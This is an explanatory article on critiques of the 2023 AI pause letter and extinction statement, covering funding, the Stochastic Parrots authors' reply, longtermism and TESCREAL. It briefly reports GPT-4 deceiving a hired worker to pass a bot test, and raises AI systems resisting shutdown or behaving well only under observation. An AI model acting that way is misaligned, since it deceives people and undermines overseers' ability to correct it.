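# Privilege critiques of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

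## The 2023 warnings and the charge of privilege

The privilege critiques are objections to the public warnings about existential risk from artificial intelligence that researchers, executives and campaigners issued in 2023. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Critics, many of them from AI ethics, labour and civil rights, argued that the warnings reflected the priorities of powerful technologists and overlooked the harms that AI systems and their makers already cause, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and misinformation. Most of the argument was about an open letter in March and a one-sentence statement in May. It intensified again in November, when the British government held a summit on AI safety.

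### From GPT-4 to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT, while rival companies were hurrying similar products to market. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), soon known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, the prominent AI scientist who founded the Quebec institute, signed on 29 March. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* recounted that the organisers had meant to keep the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early and false names, including Xi Jinping's, got onto the list of signatories.

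On 31 March, the researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter, which cites their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in support of its first sentence. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harm comes from people and corporations deploying automated systems now, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

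The Center for AI Safety released the second warning, the extinction statement, on 30 May. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By then the British prime minister's office had spoken of extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) pointed this out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, while disputing that the risk deserved such priority. On 1 and 2 November the British government brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park for an international summit on AI safety, and the guest list also drew complaints.

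### What the two documents contain

The pause letter's central demand was narrow. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, described the companies affected as a very small pool. It also conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" needed a definition, and suggested a limit on the computation used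 in a training run.

The pause letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". These proposals got little attention in the later argument.

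The signatories present the harms as four questions. They ask whether people should let AI flood the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehood, and whether to hand every job to machines, even the satisfying ones. They also ask whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions concern things that language models in 2023 could already do or plausibly begin to do, while the last two concern machines that nobody had built. The signatories add that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", which fits badly with the picture of the letter as a manifesto for technology barons.

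The body of the letter, though, omits some of the critics' own subjects, namely discrimination, surveillance, the workers who label data and moderate content, and AI's environmental effects. On 31 March, after the criticism had started, the Future of Life Institute added discrimination, bias, effects on labour and environmental damage to its stated concerns in the FAQ.

The 22-word extinction statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a societal-scale danger. It contains no policy or deadline and does not require signatories to stop doing anything. A preamble more than twice as long, summarised in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks from AI and attributed the statement's brevity to the difficulty of speaking openly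 about the most severe ones. An announcement of the release, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim more openly, as making existential risk from AI a concern that people can express in public without embarrassment.

A company that followed the pause letter would have lost six months of work on its next model, but its chief executive could sign the extinction statement without any such loss.

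### The organisations and their money

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. Its staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused charities. Everyone else saw the text only when asked to sign. Elon Musk's signature affected how people received the letter. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from a pause, and had left it on poor terms in 2018.

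He had also given the institute money, though early reports were wrong about his share of its funding. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Reuters originally called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, but later corrected this to "a major donor". PC Gamer put the foundation's 2021 gift at about $4.2 million and called it the largest listed donor. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show contributions of $670.5 million that year, up from less than half a million in 2020. On these figures, the Musk Foundation supplied about 0.6% of the 2021 total. The donors' names do not appear in the filings shown there, but the institute says on its *Finances* page that Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a major unconditional gift in 2021 and is its largest donor "by far".

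Musk's money probably mattered more at the start. He provided the seed funding for the institute's first grant programme in AI safety, and the institute received only about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020. Its current policy is to refuse donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task), including Musk's.

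The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, does technical research, trains newcomers to the field and argues for policies against catastrophic risk. Its largest known backer in this period was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), from the couple's own foundation, records another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement. An exit grant of $1.87 million followed in October, enough for roughly a year's operations according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed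 cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $6.5 million in 2022, and GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported that the managers of the bankrupt company were looking into recovering it.

One smaller grant bears directly on the suspicion that AI companies were behind the statement. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities, lists $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit arm to the Center for AI Safety, and its *Form 990* for 2024 lists the same sum. OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the statement, therefore also funded the organisation that published it, although the 2023 return does not give the month and the money may have arrived after the statement came out in May. The amount was small next to the $5.9 million in Open Philanthropy grants that year. The 2023 return also lists a larger gift, $395,000 to New York University for work on ethics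 and journalism, so it is hard to read the list as showing a preference for talk of extinction.

The critics' side included the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in December 2021, a year after her disputed departure from Google, to do AI research outside the large companies. Neither side relied on small donations from the public. DAIR's initial funding came from philanthropic foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Open Society.

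### AI ethics, AI safety and longtermism

People in these disputes sort themselves, and more often each other, into two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers work mainly on present harms. They ask whether a hiring system discriminates, who labelled the training data and for what wage, and who is accountable for a wrongful arrest after a false face match. AI safety researchers work mainly on severe risks from more capable systems, such as a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction, or one that helps somebody build a biological weapon.

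Concerns about AI's present harms and about existential risk overlap more than the quarrel suggests. The pause letter cites twelve works in support of its opening sentence, including both the Stochastic Parrots paper and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of AI safety. Another of the twelve, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, treats current AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. Dori-Hacohen still objected to the letter, telling Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war.

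Longtermism is the moral view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents reason that people matter equally whenever they live, and that future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. If a trillion people could live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, a million of those lives. Critics worry that, by this reasoning, almost no injustice to living people could outweigh the interests of a large enough future population.

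Critics also described longtermism by its wilder visions. The Stochastic Parrots authors, in a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and associated it with enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* described longtermism as a duty to do whatever it takes to reach a techno-utopia. Some longtermists do entertain such futures, but the definition of longtermism does not require them. Worrying about extinction does not require longtermism either. Anyone who expects a disaster within their own lifetime can worry about the eight billion people alive now, without considering future generations.

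### Four claims inside one charge

Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter's narrative about AI benefits the institute's supporters, then added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." These are two of four separate accusations in the wider criticism. They need different evidence, and one can be true where another is false. For example, a landlord might warn that the wiring in his building could start a fire. He is richer than his tenants, so the claim that he is privileged holds. If he pays for the rewiring himself and cannot raise the rent afterwards, the claim that he gave the warning for profit fails. Establishing whether the wiring is dangerous would still require an inspection.

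The membership claim is that the people who issued the warnings were unusually rich, powerful or socially advantaged. Lazar and colleagues made a mild form of it when they called the signatories of the extinction statement a powerful group of AI technologists. Researchers can settle the claim using signature lists, job titles, shareholdings and guest lists, once they specify a comparison group. Any group of professors and chief executives would be unusually advantaged compared with the world's population, and so would their best-known critics. Comparing the signatories with AI researchers who did not sign is a stricter and more useful test. If the signatories were no wealthier or better placed than those colleagues, the claim would have little support.

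According to the blind-spot claim, this advantage led the signatories to overlook or underrate present harms. To support it, critics would have to show both that the signatories rated those harms too low and that their advantage was the cause. A document's omission of these harms is poor evidence of the signatories' views, since people leave things out of a short text for many reasons and most signatories didn't help write either document. Interviews, surveys and the signatories' other work are better evidence. The FAQ's assurance that its publisher cared about discrimination is weak evidence because it was a response to criticism. The same page's list of earlier support for the EU's AI Act and for American standards on AI risk is stronger evidence because anyone can check it. As for the cause, if people without money or status who know the same facts rank the risks in the same order, then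 something other than privilege produced the ranking.

The interest claim is that the warnings served the money, power or reputation of those who issued them, and it has to be tested separately for each document. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would hold OpenAI in place while competitors caught up, including some that employed people who had signed. Reuters reported that Tegmark answered that kind of suspicion by saying that Musk had played no part in drafting the pause letter and that it was not about one company. That argument cannot work for the extinction statement, which OpenAI's own chief executive signed. There the suspicion was of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Grants, investments and lobbying records can show who stood to gain, but they cannot by themselves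 show why anybody signed, since people sometimes profit from saying what they believe. Signatories who gave up income or position, or who had nothing to gain, would count against the claim.

The last claim, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) made this criticism of both documents. Of the four claims, only this one is about the audience, and it could be true even if the people giving the warnings were poor and disinterested. Researchers can look for distraction in news coverage, search data, research budgets and legislation, but they need to know what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing fast in 2023, so stories about bias could have become more numerous while making up a smaller share of the total,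 and a critic and a defender could each cite a correct figure. Experiments partly avoid this problem. If one group reads about extinction and a similar group does not, and both then rate their concern about bias or lost jobs, any difference between them comes from the reading. Such an experiment measures only what individuals say shortly afterwards, and a minister's agenda or a foundation's budget could still shift in another direction.

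## The Stochastic Parrots authors' statement and the replies to it

The four researchers who answered the pause letter on 31 March had made their own case against large language models two years earlier. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big language models should get. They use "language model" to mean a system that learns to predict a word or other piece of text from the text around it. These models were growing fast. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion.

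"Stochastic Parrots" began with environmental harm. It cited an estimate that one training procedure, which automatically tried out many model designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case, since training a single BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also objected that the people harmed were often not the ones who benefited. Its example was the Maldives, which will probably be under water by 2100, while nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Most language technology, it said, serves "those who already have the most privilege in society". Privilege was therefore one of the paper's themes well before anyone proposed a pause.

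They found the same slant in the training data. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men and nearly as many were under 30. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, which also removed a lot of harmless writing by gay and transgender people. A model trained on such data picks up its prejudices and can pass them on to readers and later models.

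The paper's title comes from its argument that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training data, "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot might. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as people do with any language, and may then trust a text for which nobody is accountable. Bender and colleagues describe a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document, to work out in advance who might be hurt, and to look for research directions other than ever larger models. Even a weak model can cause most of these harms if people believe what it produces.

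### A disputed footnote

The pause letter's first sentence asserts that extensive research has shown that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper is the first of twelve works cited in the footnote. Gebru objected on Twitter on 30 March, in a post reproduced by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. She wrote that one of the paper's main points is that claiming human-competitive intelligence itself does some of the greatest harm, and that the letter's position is therefore roughly the opposite of the paper's.

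The paper does not use that phrase, but her reading is fair. Bender and colleagues deny that language models understand language, however well they score on tests of understanding, and warn that hype about the models misleads the public and researchers.

Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. But the four rejected that sentence itself, so his answer doesn't help here, though it is reasonable as a general rule about citations. They agreed that language models pose serious risks but did not think the risks had anything to do with intelligence that competes with ours. The institute could have avoided the problem by citing the paper one paragraph later, beside the question about propaganda and untruth.

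Dori-Hacohen, whose paper is in the same footnote, objected instead that existing AI already worsens existential dangers by influencing people's decisions about them. If she is right, a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would not address this existential risk. Her view also complicates the Stochastic Parrots authors' contrast between hypothetical existential risks and actual present harms, because on her account a catastrophe would come about through some of those present harms. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, she agreed with parts of the letter and objected to how it used her work.

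She also told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" of Musk to sign a warning about falsehoods flooding the internet. Watchdogs had reported more misinformation on Twitter since he bought it, and the company was about to introduce new fees for the data her laboratory used to study the problem. Her criticism is relevant to Musk's consistency but has little bearing on the letter, which he did not write.

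### "Powerful digital minds"

In their joint statement, the four authors said they agreed with a number of the pause letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them first. They complained, in a passage quoted by Fox Business, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and turned the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". By their reasoning, the letter itself did a small amount of the harm it warned about. They argued that inflated language leads people to believe that a sentient being is behind the text, and that people who believe this will trust a chatbot's output too readily and, when something goes wrong, blame the machine rather than the company that built it.

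Bender had already gone through the letter paragraph by paragraph in a social media thread. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, whose headline supports the letter's main point, reported that she called the letter a "hot mess". The letter describes systems that "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. Bender replied that the creators could control ChatGPT by not offering it to everyone, and that outsiders would understand it much better if companies published their training data and designs. She also objected to the letter's phrase "AI-caused harm" because it leaves out the people who decide to use the system.

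Her point about publishing is good, but the one about control is weaker. A company that keeps a product off the market has controlled its own sales, but it still can't predict what the product will do once somebody uses it, which is what worried the letter's drafters.

The most detailed early critique came from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, on 29 March. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, accepted that misinformation, jobs and safety are among the main risks of AI, but argued that the letter focuses on the wrong version of each. In response to the letter's question about machines flooding the world with propaganda, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hard part is getting people to read propaganda, not writing it. They worried more about ordinary users relying on plausible mistakes,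 as when the news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41.

On jobs, they doubted that a high score on a bar exam shows a model can do a lawyer's work. They pointed to workers paid less than $2 an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT, and to artists whose pictures companies had used without payment. They preferred to talk about security rather than safety. People had already tricked most released chatbots into revealing confidential details, and an assistant with access to someone's email could do much more harm. They called the letter's approach "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a product's power and so helps to advertise it.

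Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a pause could not work. Language models cost far less than nuclear weapons, many people know how to build them, and a compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They thought regulators should instead apply product-safety and consumer-protection law to each application. The ease of building and running models is a strong objection to a moratorium, but it is in tension with their charge that the dangers are science fiction, because if dangerous models ever arrive, copies that run on laptops would make the situation worse.

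The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype in its FAQ on the same day as the joint statement. Its staff wrote that AI could already compete with people at many tasks and that many leading scientists thought artificial general intelligence was achievable. The staff knew of no natural law that ruled it out, so they assumed that it was possible and might come sooner than many had expected, though they conceded that they could be wrong.

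They offered examples from existing systems for readers who still thought this was hype. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented GPT-4 tricking a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. They also cited a news report of a man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. That case supports the 2021 paper at least as much as it supports the letter, since the harm came from a person attributing meaning, and perhaps a mind, to generated text.

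Bender made her case again in August 2023, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, wrote in Scientific American that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, extends the argument to the whole industry and treats both people who promise utopia and people who predict doom as promoters of the same product.

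The part of this argument that called human-competitive AI imaginary has turned out to be wrong. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The New York Times reported the result in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

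Kapoor and Narayanan may still have been right that GPT-4's exam results were weak evidence of how useful it was in 2023. The new results also don't show that any model is conscious or how likely extinction is. But the letter was about future systems, and its drafters were right that machines competitive with skilled people were coming. Critics who want to dismiss existential risk today need a reason other than the claim that such machines are a fantasy.

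### Workers, data and the power to decide

The statement's account of present harms does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Its list, reproduced by PC Gamer, begins with the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of companies. The second harm is the spread of synthetic media, which repeats old forms of oppression and makes it harder to know what is true. The third is the concentration of power in a few hands, which deepens social inequality.

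The letter touches on propaganda and concentrated power, but not on data theft or the treatment of workers inside the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a set of recommendations for governments dated 12 April, addresses some of what the letter left out. It says that AI systems already tend to amplify discrimination and further marginalize disadvantaged communities. It gives the example of a credit-scoring system biased against an ethnic group, asks national agencies to keep records of incidents such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, and warns of "enormous power in the hands of a small number of unelected corporations". A footnote treats reports of companies cutting their ethics teams as evidence that safeguards were failing.

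Most of that was consistent with the critics' views, though it came two weeks after their complaint. The two sides still differed greatly on data. The Future of Life Institute addressed only theft from AI companies, while the Stochastic Parrots authors objected to companies taking other people's work. After someone leaked Meta's model LLaMA online in March 2023, the institute wanted governments to require hidden marks in models so that their owners could trace and sue whoever leaked them.

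The line about privilege responds to two phrases in the letter. The drafters wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", and they wanted well-funded institutions for "coping with" the disruption that AI would cause. The four authors answered that they did not accept a duty to adapt to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals" or to whatever those people choose to make and spread. In context, the privileged individuals are mainly the people who build AI. The authors objected that the letter treated the builders' plans as inevitable, because they saw the race to build larger models as a set of decisions made for profit that people could make differently.

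This is a claim about who has the right to decide, and it could hold even if the letter's drafters had no blind spot. On paper, both sides objected to leaving such decisions to tech leaders. The four authors thought that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide either, and they wanted a say for artists, gig workers, migrants facing automated border controls and the people who filter chatbots' output. The letter's text supports them on this last point, since its plan gives roles only to AI labs, outside experts and policymakers, and none to the people affected by the technology.

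### Shared proposals

In the passages quoted in Coldewey's (2023) TechCrunch article, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, the authors asked for rules that could apply to products already on sale. They wanted people to always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies to be required to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted companies that build generative systems to be responsible for making them safe and accountable for what they produce.

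The table compares these demands, and related ones from the 2021 paper and Bender's thread, with those in the pause letter and the institute's policy paper.

| Proposal | Stochastic Parrots authors | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Yes; they raised watermarks in 2021 | Yes, along with laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves |
| Legal responsibility for makers | Yes, for whatever their systems produce | Yes, with strict liability for general-purpose systems |
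| Publishing training data and model design | Yes, by law | Not among its seven recommendations |
| Limiting datasets to what developers can document | Yes | No |
| Outside audits before release | Warned in 2021 that audits miss harms nobody thought to test for | Yes, mandatory for powerful or high-risk systems |
| Six-month pause on larger models | Rejected speed as the main question | Yes |
| Tracking and restricting computing power | Not proposed | Yes |
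| Public money for technical safety research | Bender would put other disciplines first | Yes, including at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratories |

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. The institute arguably went further than its critics on liability. Under strict liability, a victim must prove only that the company's system did the damage, not that the company was careless. A loan applicant who faced discrimination could use such a law as easily as the victim of a future disaster.

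Even on the pause, the two sides are closer than they seem. In 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether larger language models were needed at all and urged researchers to back away from building them. That was a more demanding request than a six-month pause, although it was addressed to researchers and didn't call for a government ban. Bender wrote in her thread that she and her co-authors had warned about the rush to ever larger models, but never because the models would be too powerful.

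The two sides disagree mainly about openness and computing power. A regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe will monitor chips and secure the finished model, while one worried about bias or stolen work will want outsiders to inspect the system. Kapoor and Narayanan expected talk of catastrophe to favour secrecy, and noted that OpenAI had already cited the danger of propaganda to justify publishing so little about GPT-4. A government could require developers to open their training data to inspection and keep the model itself secure, but neither side spelled that out in the spring of 2023.

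Data & Society, a research institute in New York, endorsed the statement in *AI Harms Are Already Here* and proposed starting from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in October 2022. The institute wanted the government to give the principles legal force, which they lacked.

### From longtermism to TESCREAL

The four authors also attacked the philosophy they saw behind the letter. Its hypothetical risks, they wrote, "are the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI systems in use. The link to longtermism had some basis in the institute's background, but it describes the letter's argument poorly. The letter contains no appeal to trillions of future people and no claim that their interests outweigh those of the living. The four authors also overstated their case in saying that longtermism ignores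 present harms. Longtermism by definition doesn't require this, though a longtermist may well give those harms a low priority.

Gebru developed the charge with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the paper argues that seven interlocking ideologies explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that look forward to enhanced humans, superintelligent machines and life spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI. Effective altruism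 is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

Gebru and Torres make a historical claim and a technical one. The historical claim is that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that their ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by selective breeding. They argue that eugenic attitudes about race, class and disability remain common among people building AGI. They think this history also explains why hope and fear about AGI come from the same circles. Torres had told Popular Science in 2023 that longtermists promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires believed them, companies started work, and then the same people became alarmed at the speed of progress. Gebru and Torres set out the theory again in a public discussion, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*,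 which Truthdig ran in a series on modern eugenics.

Critics objected to the bundle itself. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist think tank in 2023, when the acronym was already in use, called it a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. In the magazine Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat quarrelling groups as a single movement and mistake philosophers' thought experiments for plans. These objections have some force, because a transhumanist who wants AGI as soon as possible and a rationalist who wants it banned want opposite things from a government, even though they may have attended the same conferences. Torres's account explains how a few founders and funders came to care about AGI better than it explains why thousands of people signed the pause letter.

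If Gebru and Torres are entirely right about the eugenic ancestry, that would be a good reason to look for prejudice in what these companies build, but it would not be evidence about whether a very capable AI system can escape its makers' control.

The technical claim has had less attention and deserves more. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose because they know what it is supposed to do and in what conditions. They say nobody can test an undefined, all-purpose system for safety in that way, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks. The pause letter's drafters took a similar position when they objected to "unpredictable black-box models" and demanded proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. The two sides reached much the same conclusion about general-purpose AI, although they describe each other's ideas as dangerous or as a distraction.

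The same issue of First Monday contains a version of the privilege critique that depends less on anyone's beliefs. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argue that what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues seems "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If that is true, a field could neglect a subject even if none of its researchers were prejudiced. This claim is also easier to check than one about ideology, because publications and grants leave records.

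### When a speaker's privilege counts

The best-known form of the blind-spot claim is Mitchell's remark to Reuters that ignoring active harms is a privilege. Others put it more harshly. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in the German design-school journal Umbau, took the letter's confident tone as a sign of "white male privilege" and concluded that the people behind the letter knew nothing of earlier critical work on AI.

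The blind-spot claim is that the signatories probably underrate AI's present harms, because those harms rarely fall on professors and company founders, and people tend to underrate dangers that don't affect them. This is a reasonable guess to make before learning what the signatories actually think. Critics often conclude from it that we should not believe the signatories' warning about extinction, but that doesn't follow. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from.

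A speaker's bias can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose you put the chance of some disaster at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then a group of experts warns you about it. If they would be four times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. If you then learn that they would have given the warning either way, because it suits their picture of the world, you go back to 5%. To go lower, you would need a reason to think the danger is unreal, and the speakers' wealth is not one.

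The critics have a better case than their opponents usually admit. The pause letter contains very little argument. It consists of four questions, some footnotes and a long list of distinguished names. Most readers could not check the footnotes, so the letter relied on their trust in the signatories. That makes it fair to ask who the signatories are, what they have at stake and what they are likely to miss. These questions become less relevant as the evidence improves, because readers can then check the claims without knowing who made them.

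A speaker's position also matters when the claim is about priorities. Arguing that extinction risk should come first involves a judgement about whose losses can wait, as well as the factual claim that AI could kill everyone. People who will bear none of those losses are badly placed to make that judgement alone. Mitchell had told Reuters that the letter "asserts a set of priorities", so this was at least part of what she meant.

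The safety advocates' replies answer some of these points better than others. Hendrycks told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths, more than enough to justify serious work. This answers critics who think the risk is small, but not those who think there is no risk or suspect that the probability is made up. The Future of Life Institute did offer some support for taking the probability seriously by citing a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But critics who distrust the experts will not be persuaded by a survey of their opinions.

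Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that the two "are not mutually exclusive challenges". That is true, and it rules out the crude version of the charge, that caring about extinction means caring about nothing else. But it leaves open how to divide limited money and political attention between them.

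The critics' best answer is in the 2021 paper's discussion of testing language models for bias. Bender and colleagues point out that you must already know which groups to test for. Auditors in the United States usually start from categories that American law protects, such as race and gender, and may miss people who are mistreated for reasons the auditors have never come across. Even well-meaning, intelligent auditors need someone involved who knows about the problem. Philosophers call the general idea standpoint theory, which holds that people in different social positions find different things easy to notice, and that those at the bottom often see failures that people at the top can't see.

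The institute's staff listed the people they consulted on the draft of the pause letter, but the list includes none of the four researchers whose paper is cited first in the letter's first footnote. Consulting any of them would probably have got discrimination, data workers and energy use into the text, and would certainly have corrected the footnote. The staff asked people they knew, which can explain the omission without supposing that anyone was indifferent to those harms.

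The same reasoning applies to the critics. Someone who has spent a career studying discrimination knows where to look for it, but may not think to check whether a model behaves well only while its makers are watching. A worker who filtered violent text for ChatGPT can tell a regulator what the job was like and what it did to her, and professors' signatures can't replace her evidence. But neither she nor Tegmark has an advantage in judging whether a future system would resist being shut down, apart from whatever he can show from experiments.

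## The extinction statement and the charge that it served AI companies

By the end of May, some of the people building AI were also warning about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists them first among the notable signatories, above the Turing Award winners and writers of standard textbooks. Critics of the pause letter had mostly asked what its signatories were overlooking. Now they could also ask why people who thought their product might kill everyone kept making it.

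On the day the statement was released, Goudarzi asked why AI's makers were still building it, remarking that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami and that they could put the brakes on. Lazar and colleagues suggested that signatories who believed the warning should shut down their data centres. Bender raised the same question, "why are you still building it?", when speaking to the journalist Matteo Wong.

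*Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) recounts that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had spent several weeks before the statement asking governments for limited regulation. Two weeks before he signed it, Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical. A few days later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's new AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said it had no plans to leave. Bender concluded that sensible regulation was threatening the business model. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's mission required work on both current and longer-term risks.

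The statement's brevity also invited suspicion. Hendrycks told the New York Times, in a remark quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He was probably right, and the brevity helped people who disagreed about policy to sign the same sentence. But nobody could tell from the statement what Altman wanted governments to do, so critics looked at what OpenAI was asking for elsewhere.

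### Privilege, hype and priorities

Only some of the critics in the following months accused the signatories of privilege. Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, did so most directly, combining the membership claim with the blind-spot claim. In the 1 June Democracy Now! broadcast *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, she said that the people now raising futuristic risks were "mostly white men who are in the tech industry". She said they had paid no attention when women such as Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble warned years earlier about existing harms.

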